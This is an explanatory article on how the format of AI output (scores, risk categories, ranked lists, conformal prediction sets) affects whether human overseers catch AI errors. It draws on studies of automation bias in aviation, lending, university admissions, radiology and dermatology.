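# Does the format of AI output decide whether human oversight works?

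## The output formats, and what counts as catching an error

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, reviews what an AI system produces and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Lenders, hospitals and online platforms all use it. Oversight protects people only to the extent that the overseer notices when the system is wrong. That depends on the overseer's skill and time, and it may also depend on the format in which the overseer receives the AI's judgment. The format could be a bare number, a ranked list, a paragraph of reasons, or nothing at all on cases that the system declines to judge.

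In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) gave 121 people loan applications to decide on, each with an AI recommendation. Each application showed six facts: the borrower's monthly income and credit score, and the loan's size, interest rate, term in months and monthly instalment. Imagine an applicant who earns $4,500 a month, has a middling credit score and wants to borrow $12,000 over three years at 13%, or about $404 a month. Suppose the AI's verdict (its answer on the case) is to decline, but she would have repaid the loan in full. What information could help the loan officer catch the error?

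A score shows the officer where the applicant falls on a scale the developer chose, such as a risk of 71 out of 100, perhaps with a red label beside it. A ranking places the applicant among others, say 183rd of the week's 200, but doesn't show whether the 183rd is a bad risk or only slightly worse than the 100th. A probability gives an expected frequency, so if the system is calibrated, about 34 in every 100 applicants shown with a 34% chance of default will default.

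An explanation gives reasons alongside the verdict. Jakubik and colleagues showed one group how much weight the model gave to each of the six facts, and another group the profit or loss the model predicted from lending and from refusing. A language model would more likely give a paragraph of prose or a written-out chain of reasoning. An evidence-only display omits the verdict and shows material that bears on it, such as the applicant's payment history or the outcomes of similar loans, and the officer draws a conclusion alone. Under abstention, the system gives no verdict on this application and leaves the decision to the officer, but still gives verdicts on others. Real products mix these formats, and a score becomes a verdict once someone sets a cutoff, such as 70.

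The overseer catches an error when the AI's verdict is wrong and the overseer's final answer is right. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer catches. A false override occurs when the overseer rejects a correct output. Where the display shows no verdict, an experimenter can still count catches as the cases that people got right and the system alone would have got wrong. These measures all require knowing the right answer. In lending, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so Jakubik and colleagues had to score their participants against estimated outcomes.

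### Automation bias

The worry that people stop checking a machine that is usually right predates today's AI and developed in aviation. By the 1990s, computers on airliners were calculating routes, monitoring the engines and reporting faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term automation bias for the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". One kind, an omission error, is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. The other, a commission error, is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence from other instruments.

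Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a commission error in simulated flights, where the alerting system reported an engine fire that did not exist. Experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

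The pilots' experiment had no comparison group flying without automation, so it could not show how much the aid contributed to their errors. Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, included such a group. Eighty students worked a simple flight simulator with gauges to watch and map positions to report. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed doing. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to prompt students on six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without the aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted them.

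These students underestimated the machine's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Skitka also tried remedies on a second group of 144. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

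Automation complacency is a related term for a slightly different situation. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention and the automated one loses out. Automation bias in the wider sense doesn't require competing tasks, since a loan officer with a single application and plenty of time can still accept the system's verdict instead of reading the file. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, an issue brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the concept to AI. It compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users. The same pattern has begun to appear in medical research. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) reviews studies in which the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when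 the AI's suggestions were wrong, and in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed bad advice. He rates this evidence as weaker than the trials showing benefit because it comes from single studies or limited designs.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Automation bias is a tendency in people, which researchers measure by counting its results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines over-reliance as following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance as failing to follow it when it is right. In a yes-or-no task, the over-reliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate, so an overseer who catches 30% of the AI's errors over-relies on it in the other 70%.

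Researchers usually call the absence of both faults appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports one common definition, under which people rely on an AI appropriately when they agree with it where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. Complementarity is a different standard, which is met when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. They can meet it while missing most of the AI's errors. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, an overseer who catches two of its 20 errors and spoils one of its right answers brings the total to 81. That counts as complementarity if the overseer alone would have scored below 81, even though 18 of the AI's errors went uncaught.

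Even that low standard has often not been met. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

### What accuracy leaves out

One way to judge a display is by accuracy, meaning how many final decisions are correct. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance and found that accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of them. They also point out that accuracy does not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

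Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 loan applications and is right on 80. An overseer working without the AI gets 58 of those 80 right, and 12 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. When a display shows the AI's output in format A, the overseer gets 76 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 right. With format B, the overseer gets 66 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 right.

| | Right where the AI is right (of 80) | AI errors caught (of 20) | Final answers right (of 100) | Same answer as the AI (of 100) |
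|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer without the AI | 58 | 12 | 70 | 66 |
| Format A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Format B | 66 | 14 | 80 | 72 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Both displays lift accuracy from 70% to 80%, but an overseer who accepts every AI verdict also scores 80%, so final accuracy alone can't distinguish the two displays from each other or from automatic acceptance. Final accuracy equals the AI's own accuracy, plus the errors caught, minus the false overrides: 80 + 4 − 4 for format A and 80 + 14 − 14 for format B. Overseers using format B therefore catch more than three times as many of the AI's errors, which matters a great deal if the loans on which the AI errs include the ones that ruin people.

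Skitka's simulator produced a very similar result. Students with the aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid's users missed the silent events at more than ten times the normal rate, but there were too few of these events for the misses to show in the total score.

Counting how often people agree with the AI is no better. Jakubik and colleagues consider an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and an overseer who follows it two-thirds of the time. With the same rate of agreement, final accuracy is 100% if the overseer rejects only the wrong verdicts and 33.3% if the overseer rejects only right ones.

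### Catching errors as signal detection

Psychologists have long had a tool for separating how well someone can see a thing from how willing they are to report it. Signal detection theory considers an observer who must decide, case by case, whether a signal is present. For oversight, the signal is an AI error and the response is an override. A catch is then a hit and a false override is a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) models the checking of AI-assisted work this way, with corrected errors as hits and altered true statements as false alarms, and uses the two standard formulas:

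sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-override rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is how different right and wrong outputs look to the overseer, and it is 0 when they look the same. The criterion, c, is how much suspicion the overseer needs before overriding, so an overseer with a higher c agrees more readily.

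In the example, the overseer without the AI has a hit rate of 12/20 and a "false-override" rate of 22/80, where overriding means only that the overseer's answer differs from the AI's. These rates give a d′ of about 0.85. Format A, with rates of 4/20 and 4/80, gives 0.80, and format B, with 14/20 and 14/80, gives 1.46. Format A therefore did not improve the overseer's ability to tell good verdicts from bad ones, and may have slightly reduced it. Its effect was all on the criterion, which rose from 0.17 to 1.24. Format B made the errors easier to see and barely changed the criterion (0.21).

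Readiness to agree is not a fault in itself, though. The right amount depends on how often the AI errs and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold as a ratio:

β* = (chance of a right output ÷ chance of an error) × (value of leaving a right output alone + cost of a false override) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

With an AI that is right 80% of the time and equal stakes on both sides, β* is 4, so the overseer should override only when the signs of trouble are at least four times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. On the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, an overseer with format A's sensitivity who applied that threshold would catch about two of every 20 errors and reach 80.5% accuracy. This overseer can't get better at spotting errors, so the best policy is to agree with the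 AI almost every time. With format B's sensitivity, the same threshold would catch about eight of every 20 errors and give 84.5% accuracy, which is complementarity. Format B's overseer is at 80% only because they override too often for a case in which all mistakes are equally serious. If missing an error were much worse than a false override, their present habit could be better. A manager can move the threshold with an instruction or a penalty, but can't instruct an overseer to see a difference that the display doesn't bring out.

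An overseer who accepts everything has a hit rate of zero, and z of zero is infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to the count and one to the total before calculating the rate. Studies also define hits and false alarms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm, so a negative criterion there means that a person tends to accept advice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit, but their overseers are language models checking other language models. They found that a longer account of the checks supposedly behind an answer made some of these overseers more suspicious but no better at detecting errors. This shift toward suspicion is in the opposite direction to format A's.

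Human experiments show that people's criterion can shift without a change in their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no AI, some saw an AI recommendation, and some had help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those without AI. Their criterion was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who only had help exploring the evidence showed no significant shift. The signal in this study was the theme, not an AI error, so the study does not measure the catch rate directly, but it shows that a display can change which mistakes people make while leaving the number of mistakes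 about the same.

### What the overseer would have done alone

The overseer using Format A accepts 16 of the AI's 20 errors. Without any AI, the same overseer would have answered eight of those 20 cases wrong, so it would be unfair to blame the display for all 16.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built their measures around this problem. People first answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ count, because when they coincide it is impossible to say whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two ratios follow:

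relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect overseer scores 1 on both. Over-reliance is defined more narrowly here than usual, covering only cases in which the AI led someone to abandon a right answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same two ratios and also counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

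If the unaided answers in the example were first answers, and nobody abandoned a right answer that the AI shared, then format A's overseer rightly switched to the AI's answer in 18 of 22 cases, a relative AI reliance of 82%, but rightly kept their own answer in only 4 of 12, a relative self-reliance of 33%. Format B's overseer rightly switched in 8 of 22 cases (36%) and kept their own answer in 12 of 12 (100%). Format B's overseer also caught two errors after at first making the same mistake as the AI. The plain catch rate includes these two catches, but neither ratio does, because Schemmer and colleagues class them as collaboration, not reliance. They are arguably the most valuable catches for oversight, because the overseer would have missed them without help.

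The two ratios also need to be read together. In the paper's experiment, 200 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Those who saw the AI's advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which the paper takes to show that they could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 30%, meaning that they kept their first answer in 70% of the cases where it was wrong and the advice was right. Their high self-reliance therefore seems to reflect a reluctance to change their answers more than an ability to recognise wrong advice. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed about level at 69%. People discriminated slightly better, but only because they accepted more good advice.

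### Deference and detection

A display can therefore raise accuracy either by getting people to defer more to a model that is better than they are or by helping them find the model's errors. Deference is much easier to produce. *Beyond AI advice* uses its signal detection model to show that when the AI is more accurate than the person, a general tendency to accept its advice improves performance, even if the person gets no better at telling good advice from bad. For this reason, Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt many of the reported successes of explanations, which may only have led people to trust a model that was already more accurate than they were.

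Appropriate reliance can increase without people catching more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations had made people slightly more willing to follow the AI, which was right on most trials. Reporting only the increase in appropriate reliance would have suggested that oversight had improved.

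That may be good enough for a lender who wants only more correct decisions, but it is a poor result for anyone who put the loan officer there to stop the AI's mistakes. When the AI is the better judge, an officer who always defers to it will only match the AI's own accuracy, which the lender could have had without the officer.

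## Scores and risk categories

An overseer who sees only a number has very little to catch errors with. For example, a system might rate a loan applicant at 71 out of 100 for risk. The rating places her among the riskier borrowers but doesn't show which facts raised it, so the loan officer can't check whether, say, her credit score reflects an old dispute with a phone company. It also doesn't show how the alternatives compare, such as lending her $8,000 instead of $12,000. The officer can't tell how reliable the system is on this case either, because a 71 looks the same whether the developer's data included ten thousand similar borrowers or six.

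An admissions officer who sees that a model scored an applicant 6 out of 10 cannot tell whether an equally defensible model would have given an 8. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used the same method to build two models that predicted who would get into a selective American university. They trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants.

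A category leaves out even more information than a score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from American lenders, run software that sorts applications under headings such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". An applicant who barely qualifies gets the same heading as one who qualifies easily. Under some conditions, leaving out this information leads to better decisions.

### How a vaguer signal can help

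Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing a score with a statement of which side of a carefully chosen cut-off it falls on. Suppose a bank gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one, so it should lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%. The system gives an applicant a calibrated 55% chance of repaying. The loan officer distrusts the figure, mentally subtracts ten points and refuses her at 45%. If the screen had said only "above 50%", the officer would probably have approved her, because that message covers every score from 50% to 100% and so suggests a much safer applicant than 55% does. If the officer takes the typical score in that range to be 75% and subtracts the same ten points, the result is 65%, which is still enough to lend.

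The vaguer message can also backfire. Imagine five applicants whose true chances of repaying are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, and an officer who knows nothing useful that the AI lacks. Approving all five would be right 75% of the time on average. How close the officer comes to 75% depends on how many percentage points the officer takes off.

| Points the officer takes off | Expected accuracy with the exact score | Expected accuracy with "above 50%" |
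|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 75% |
| 20 | 67% | 75% |
| 30 | 57% | 25% |

An officer who subtracts 30 points from the AI's scores still approves the two strongest applicants when the exact scores are visible. An officer who sees only the message lowers 75% to 45% and refuses everyone. Coarsening the scores therefore helps people who are slightly too sceptical of the AI and hurts those who are far too sceptical. Whether it helps overall depends on how many people are in each group.

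Dreyfuss and Hoong work out the theory for any officer who responds to a higher score by becoming at least somewhat more willing to lend. An officer who weighs the evidence correctly should see the full score. If the officer weighs it incorrectly, and the designer knows what the officer privately thinks of the applicant, then some two-way split always does better than the full score. Designers rarely know that. For the ordinary case, the paper recommends the cut-off that a rational person would use with nothing but the score to go on. In their model this person lends when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

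p × gain from a repaid loan > (1 − p) × loss from a default

which means lending when p, the chance of repayment, is above loss ÷ (loss + gain). Equal stakes give a cut-off of 50%. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off rises to 80%. This rule comes close to the best possible split on two conditions. Small shifts in the cut-off must not much change who follows the message, and the cases on which officers follow it must resemble the rest.

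### The trial with loan specialists

To test the rule, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience, 149 of whom finished. The specialists judged real past applications to the lender Home Credit, for which the researchers knew whether the borrower had repaid on time. Each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw no AI output, in another they saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, and in the other three they saw a message stating whether the score was above or below a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70. They earned 10 cents for either kind of correct decision, so in theory the best cut-off was 50.

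| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.8% |
| The AI's score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The message with the cut-off at 50 beat the raw score by 4 percentage points and no AI by 6. When the analysis adjusted for how hard each application was, the advantage over the raw score shrank to about 3 points but remained statistically significant. The raw score's 2-point lead over no AI could have been due to chance. The other two cut-offs did no better than no AI, so choosing risk bands because they are round numbers may remove the AI's benefit. A cut-off of 70, for example, puts an applicant at 65, who will probably repay, in the same category as one at 10.

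For most applications, the specialists had also estimated the likelihood of repayment before they saw the AI's output. They tended to follow the message when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and relied on their own judgment outside that range, much like the officer in the last row of the first table. Most of the improvement came from approving creditworthy people whom the specialists would otherwise have refused.

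The message could not have systematically helped specialists catch the AI's errors. The AI had access to everything on the application and extracted more from it, so once the score was known, the specialist's own opinion added nothing. Following the AI on every case would have been right 82% of the time. Per 100 cases, specialists who saw the raw score changed about 12 more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and the message cut that net loss to about 8. The improvement came from better deference to the AI. A lender would gain more by removing the specialist, though Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that legal liability often prevents this.

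When offered a choice at the end, 69 of the specialists wanted the full score, 45 wanted a two-way message and 35 wanted no AI. Many of the specialists who were asked for an ideal cut-off chose one above 50, even though the pay scheme gave them no reason to be stricter. Dreyfuss and Hoong suspect this habit comes from their training, where lenders learn to look for clearly good borrowers.

### Overseers who know something the AI does not

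Now suppose the loan officer has phoned the applicant's employer and heard that the firm is closing. This news might justify refusing an applicant scored at 55% but not one scored at 95%, who may have savings to live on. If the AI reports only "above 50%" for both, the officer can't tell which of them to refuse. Replacing the score with a category removes the information the officer needs to weigh private evidence against the AI's, and private evidence is the main reason to expect a person to catch errors.

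In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an experiment in which people did have such evidence. Online participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and reported using outside sources on 64% of statements, while the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's calibrated probability for each statement and got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI.

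The equal totals combine two opposite patterns. When the AI's probability was near 50%, copying it would have been no better than a coin toss, but people got 62% right. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy it. A single cut-off at 50% works badly here because it groups the unsure cases with the confident ones on either side, so the overseer can no longer see which cases the AI is unsure about, where human help is most useful.

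Adding a third category fixes much of this. Using first-stage data, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that accuracy would be 67.3% with no AI output, 73.2% with three levels of output and 73.5% with the exact probability. In a second experiment, accuracy with three levels was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the exact probability, and both were higher than with no AI. The middle level covered probabilities from 40% to 68%. The researchers call the design "Stoplight", but they showed participants the average probability at each level (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of colours, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a red or green label.

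These results conflict less with Dreyfuss and Hoong's than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to what the people in each study knew. The loan specialists had only a subset of the AI's information, so nudging them towards its verdict could only help. The fact-checkers had knowledge to add, and hiding the AI's confidence would have left some of that knowledge unused. But the studies also differed in their tasks and participants (experienced lenders in one, members of the public in the other), so comparing them can't isolate the effect of what people knew. Both studies mainly report overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many of the AI's confident mistakes people noticed.

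### A score that barely moved decisions

Having two admissions models let Lee and colleagues run a field experiment without deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants, which would have been unethical. For each applicant, they picked at random which model's score the officers saw. For the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, chance alone therefore decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower score.

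Showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect did not grow with the gap between the two scores. When the first model's score was three steps higher than the second's, showing the higher score was associated with fewer admissions, and the effects at other gap sizes were positive in some cases and negative in others. If officers had been relying on the score, a gap of four or five steps should have produced a clear effect.

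The result is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the university admitted only 5.44% of applicants. Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but one point is nearly a fifth of that admission rate. They also can't tell whether officers ignored the score or used it but allowed for small differences. Because there is no correct answer to who deserves a place, the experiment has no AI errors to count and therefore no catch rate. It shows that an arbitrary difference in a score did not detectably change who got in, but not that the officers would have recognised a bad score.

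Several features of the setting may have protected these decisions. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and no applicant advanced or dropped out because of it. The officers were experienced, and they read recommendation letters, which the models did not receive. Lee and colleagues did not vary any of these features, so we don't know which of them mattered.

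### A category that moved decisions a great deal

Radiologists have behaved very differently. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

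| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. The least experienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a screening programme would lead to unnecessary recalls and biopsies.

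These figures don't show how much of the fall from 80% to 20% the wrong suggestions caused. The researchers did not compare the radiologists' performance with and without the AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. They compared performance after right suggestions with performance after wrong ones, and right suggestions may have raised the first figure as much as wrong ones lowered the second. Some of the 12 images may also have been hard to read.

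Smaller studies provide part of the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false mark. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, that shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. Even though its six radiologists specialized in breast imaging, they followed the wrong category in 36% of the readings in which they saw it before making their own decision. The failure rate in Dratsch's experiment was much higher.

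The suggested BI-RADS category swayed radiologists while the score didn't sway admissions officers, perhaps because the category was already in the form of the answer. A radiologist could adopt it unchanged, whereas an admissions officer with a 7 out of 10 still had to decide whether to admit. The AI had also just been right ten times in a row, which may have added to its influence. A wrong suggestion can affect the search for evidence as well as the final judgment. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. The readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Overseers who could find their own evidence may therefore still miss the AI's errors if its category leads them not to look.

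### What hotline staff could see

The best-known case of people resisting bad scores comes from child-welfare hotlines, where staff see a risk score on screen as they decide which calls about suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined calls for which the system had displayed an incorrect score. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation on those calls, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Good oversight requires this kind of selective resistance. If staff had simply distrusted the tool, they would have rejected accurate scores just as often.

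A score by itself could not have given them that ability, since a miscalculated number looks like any other. The ability probably came from the rest of their job. The person who takes the call hears the allegation, can ask how old the child is and who else is in the home, and can judge how much the caller really knows. A score computed from administrative records uses none of that conversation, so a conflict between the score and the call is a sign of error. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists had no such second source of information. The radiologists had the image, but reading it was the task they were unsure about.

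But having other information and the freedom to use it isn't enough. Lee and colleagues also cite work on the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff narrowed the gap between Black and white children in rates of investigation to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. When Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, however, judges overrode them in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Both groups used their discretion, so an override rate alone would not show whether people were correcting a tool, as the staff did, or adding their own bias, as the judges did.

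### How people weigh a risk score

Even an accurate score can distort a decision that involves more than risk. A judge setting bail has to balance the chance that a defendant will reoffend against that person's liberty, job and family, but the score covers only the chance of reoffending. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Green and Chen found that risk assessments can change how much weight people give to risk relative to other considerations. Lee and colleagues, describing this work, note that this change can undermine a policy's goals even while people's predictions improve. An evaluation that counted only correct predictions would miss this problem.

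There is also evidence from outside the laboratory, in criminal courts. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, according to research by Stevenson and Doleac that Lee and colleagues cite. But judges remained lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. If youth is a reason for mercy, the judges' leniency was not under-reliance, because the scores measured only risk.

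A risk category makes it harder to see how bad each possible mistake was judged to be, because whoever set the cut-off already made that judgement. Labelling borrowers "high risk" at a threshold of 50% implies that lending to someone who defaults is as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. The right threshold can differ between banks, so the same label can be good advice at one and poor advice at another. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. If its loan officers read "above 50%" as a recommendation to lend, they will approve many loans that lose money on average.

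### Choosing between a score and a category

A two-category output suits tasks where the AI has all the information the overseer has and uses it better, and the overseer remains for legal or institutional reasons. The designer should set the cut-off according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and show it on the screen. Overseers who have their own evidence need at least a middle category for uncertain cases, and preferably the score itself. If their main job is to catch the AI's errors, neither a category nor a score will let them do it. They have to check the application, the image or the phone call, and the display should leave them a reason to do so.

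When the AI is better informed than the overseer, oversight is failing if false overrides outnumber catches, as they did among the loan specialists. When the overseer should be adding something, oversight is failing if decisions change with the AI's score while the case stays the same. An organisation can check for this without knowing the right answers by randomly alternating between two equally good models, as Lee and colleagues did. The time overseers spend on each case can also indicate failure. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it equally likely to be true or false. That is sensible if the AI's confidence is justified, but it also means that the AI's most confident mistakes get the least scrutiny.

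## Rankings, shortlists and prediction sets

Unlike a single risk score, a list of possible answers shows the overseer alternatives when the AI's top answer looks wrong. A doctor who doubts that a dark spot is a harmless mole can see that the system's second answer is melanoma, and check the spot again for it. But the system also determines the order of the list and what it leaves out, and both affect what the doctor chooses.

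### One network, three displays

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared a list with two other ways of showing the same neural network's output. In the study, 302 clinicians from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, sorted images of pigmented skin spots into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of these displays. The list gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses. The second display gave only the probability that the spot was malignant, and the third showed similar images with known diagnoses, four for each of the seven.

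Showing clinicians the seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while the malignancy figure and the similar images brought no improvement. A malignancy figure might help someone decide whether to take a biopsy, but it can't distinguish a melanoma from another skin cancer. With the similar images, clinicians had to work out the diagnosis by comparison, which took an average of 16.5 seconds, against 4.6 with the probabilities. They also looked at fewer of the images as the test went on.

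None of the displays gave the network's top diagnosis by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the alternatives rather than just seeing an answer. Much of it probably came from seeing an answer. When clinicians changed their minds, they almost always switched to the network's first choice, and their score of 77.0% is very close to the 76.9% that the first choice alone scored in an analysis of 600 images.

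The rest of the list mattered mainly to clinicians who disagreed with the network's first choice. They typically kept their own diagnosis only if the network ranked it second or third, and they abandoned it more often when it trailed the top diagnosis by a wide margin. This works well if the correct diagnosis is ranked second. If it is ranked sixth, the clinician's disagreement is more valuable, but the clinician is less likely to maintain it.

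In a follow-up with 155 clinicians, the researchers rearranged some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The effect of the AI's help went from a median gain of 9.5 percentage points to a median loss of 6.3, and clinicians at every level of experience were susceptible. The clinicians had first answered alone, so this loss measures harm from the display itself, which Dratsch's mammography experiment could not measure. The right diagnosis was still on the screen with a lower probability, but seeing the alternatives did not protect the clinicians.

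### How conformal prediction builds a list

Seven diagnoses fit on a screen, but many tasks have hundreds of possible answers, and the designer has to cut the list somewhere. The simplest rule is to show a fixed number, such as the three likeliest. Conformal prediction instead lets the length vary, so that the lists contain the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. Each list is called a prediction set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which works with any trained classifier:

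1. Set aside *n* cases with known answers that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which in the simplest version is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A high score means that the classifier considered the truth unlikely.
3. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
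4. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a clinic wants its lists to contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time, so α is 0.2. It has nine held-out images, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, and the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

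| New image | Mole | Melanoma | Benign keratosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Mole |
| B | 50% | 35% | 15% | Mole, melanoma |
| C | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

The 80% comes from a simple argument about order. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its own score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions when all ten are sorted. It therefore has an eight-in-ten chance of being among the lowest eight, and in that case the right diagnosis is on the list. In general:

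P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the classifier is poor or its probabilities are badly calibrated, though the lists then get longer. But it requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. A clinic that buys a different camera may no longer meet that condition.

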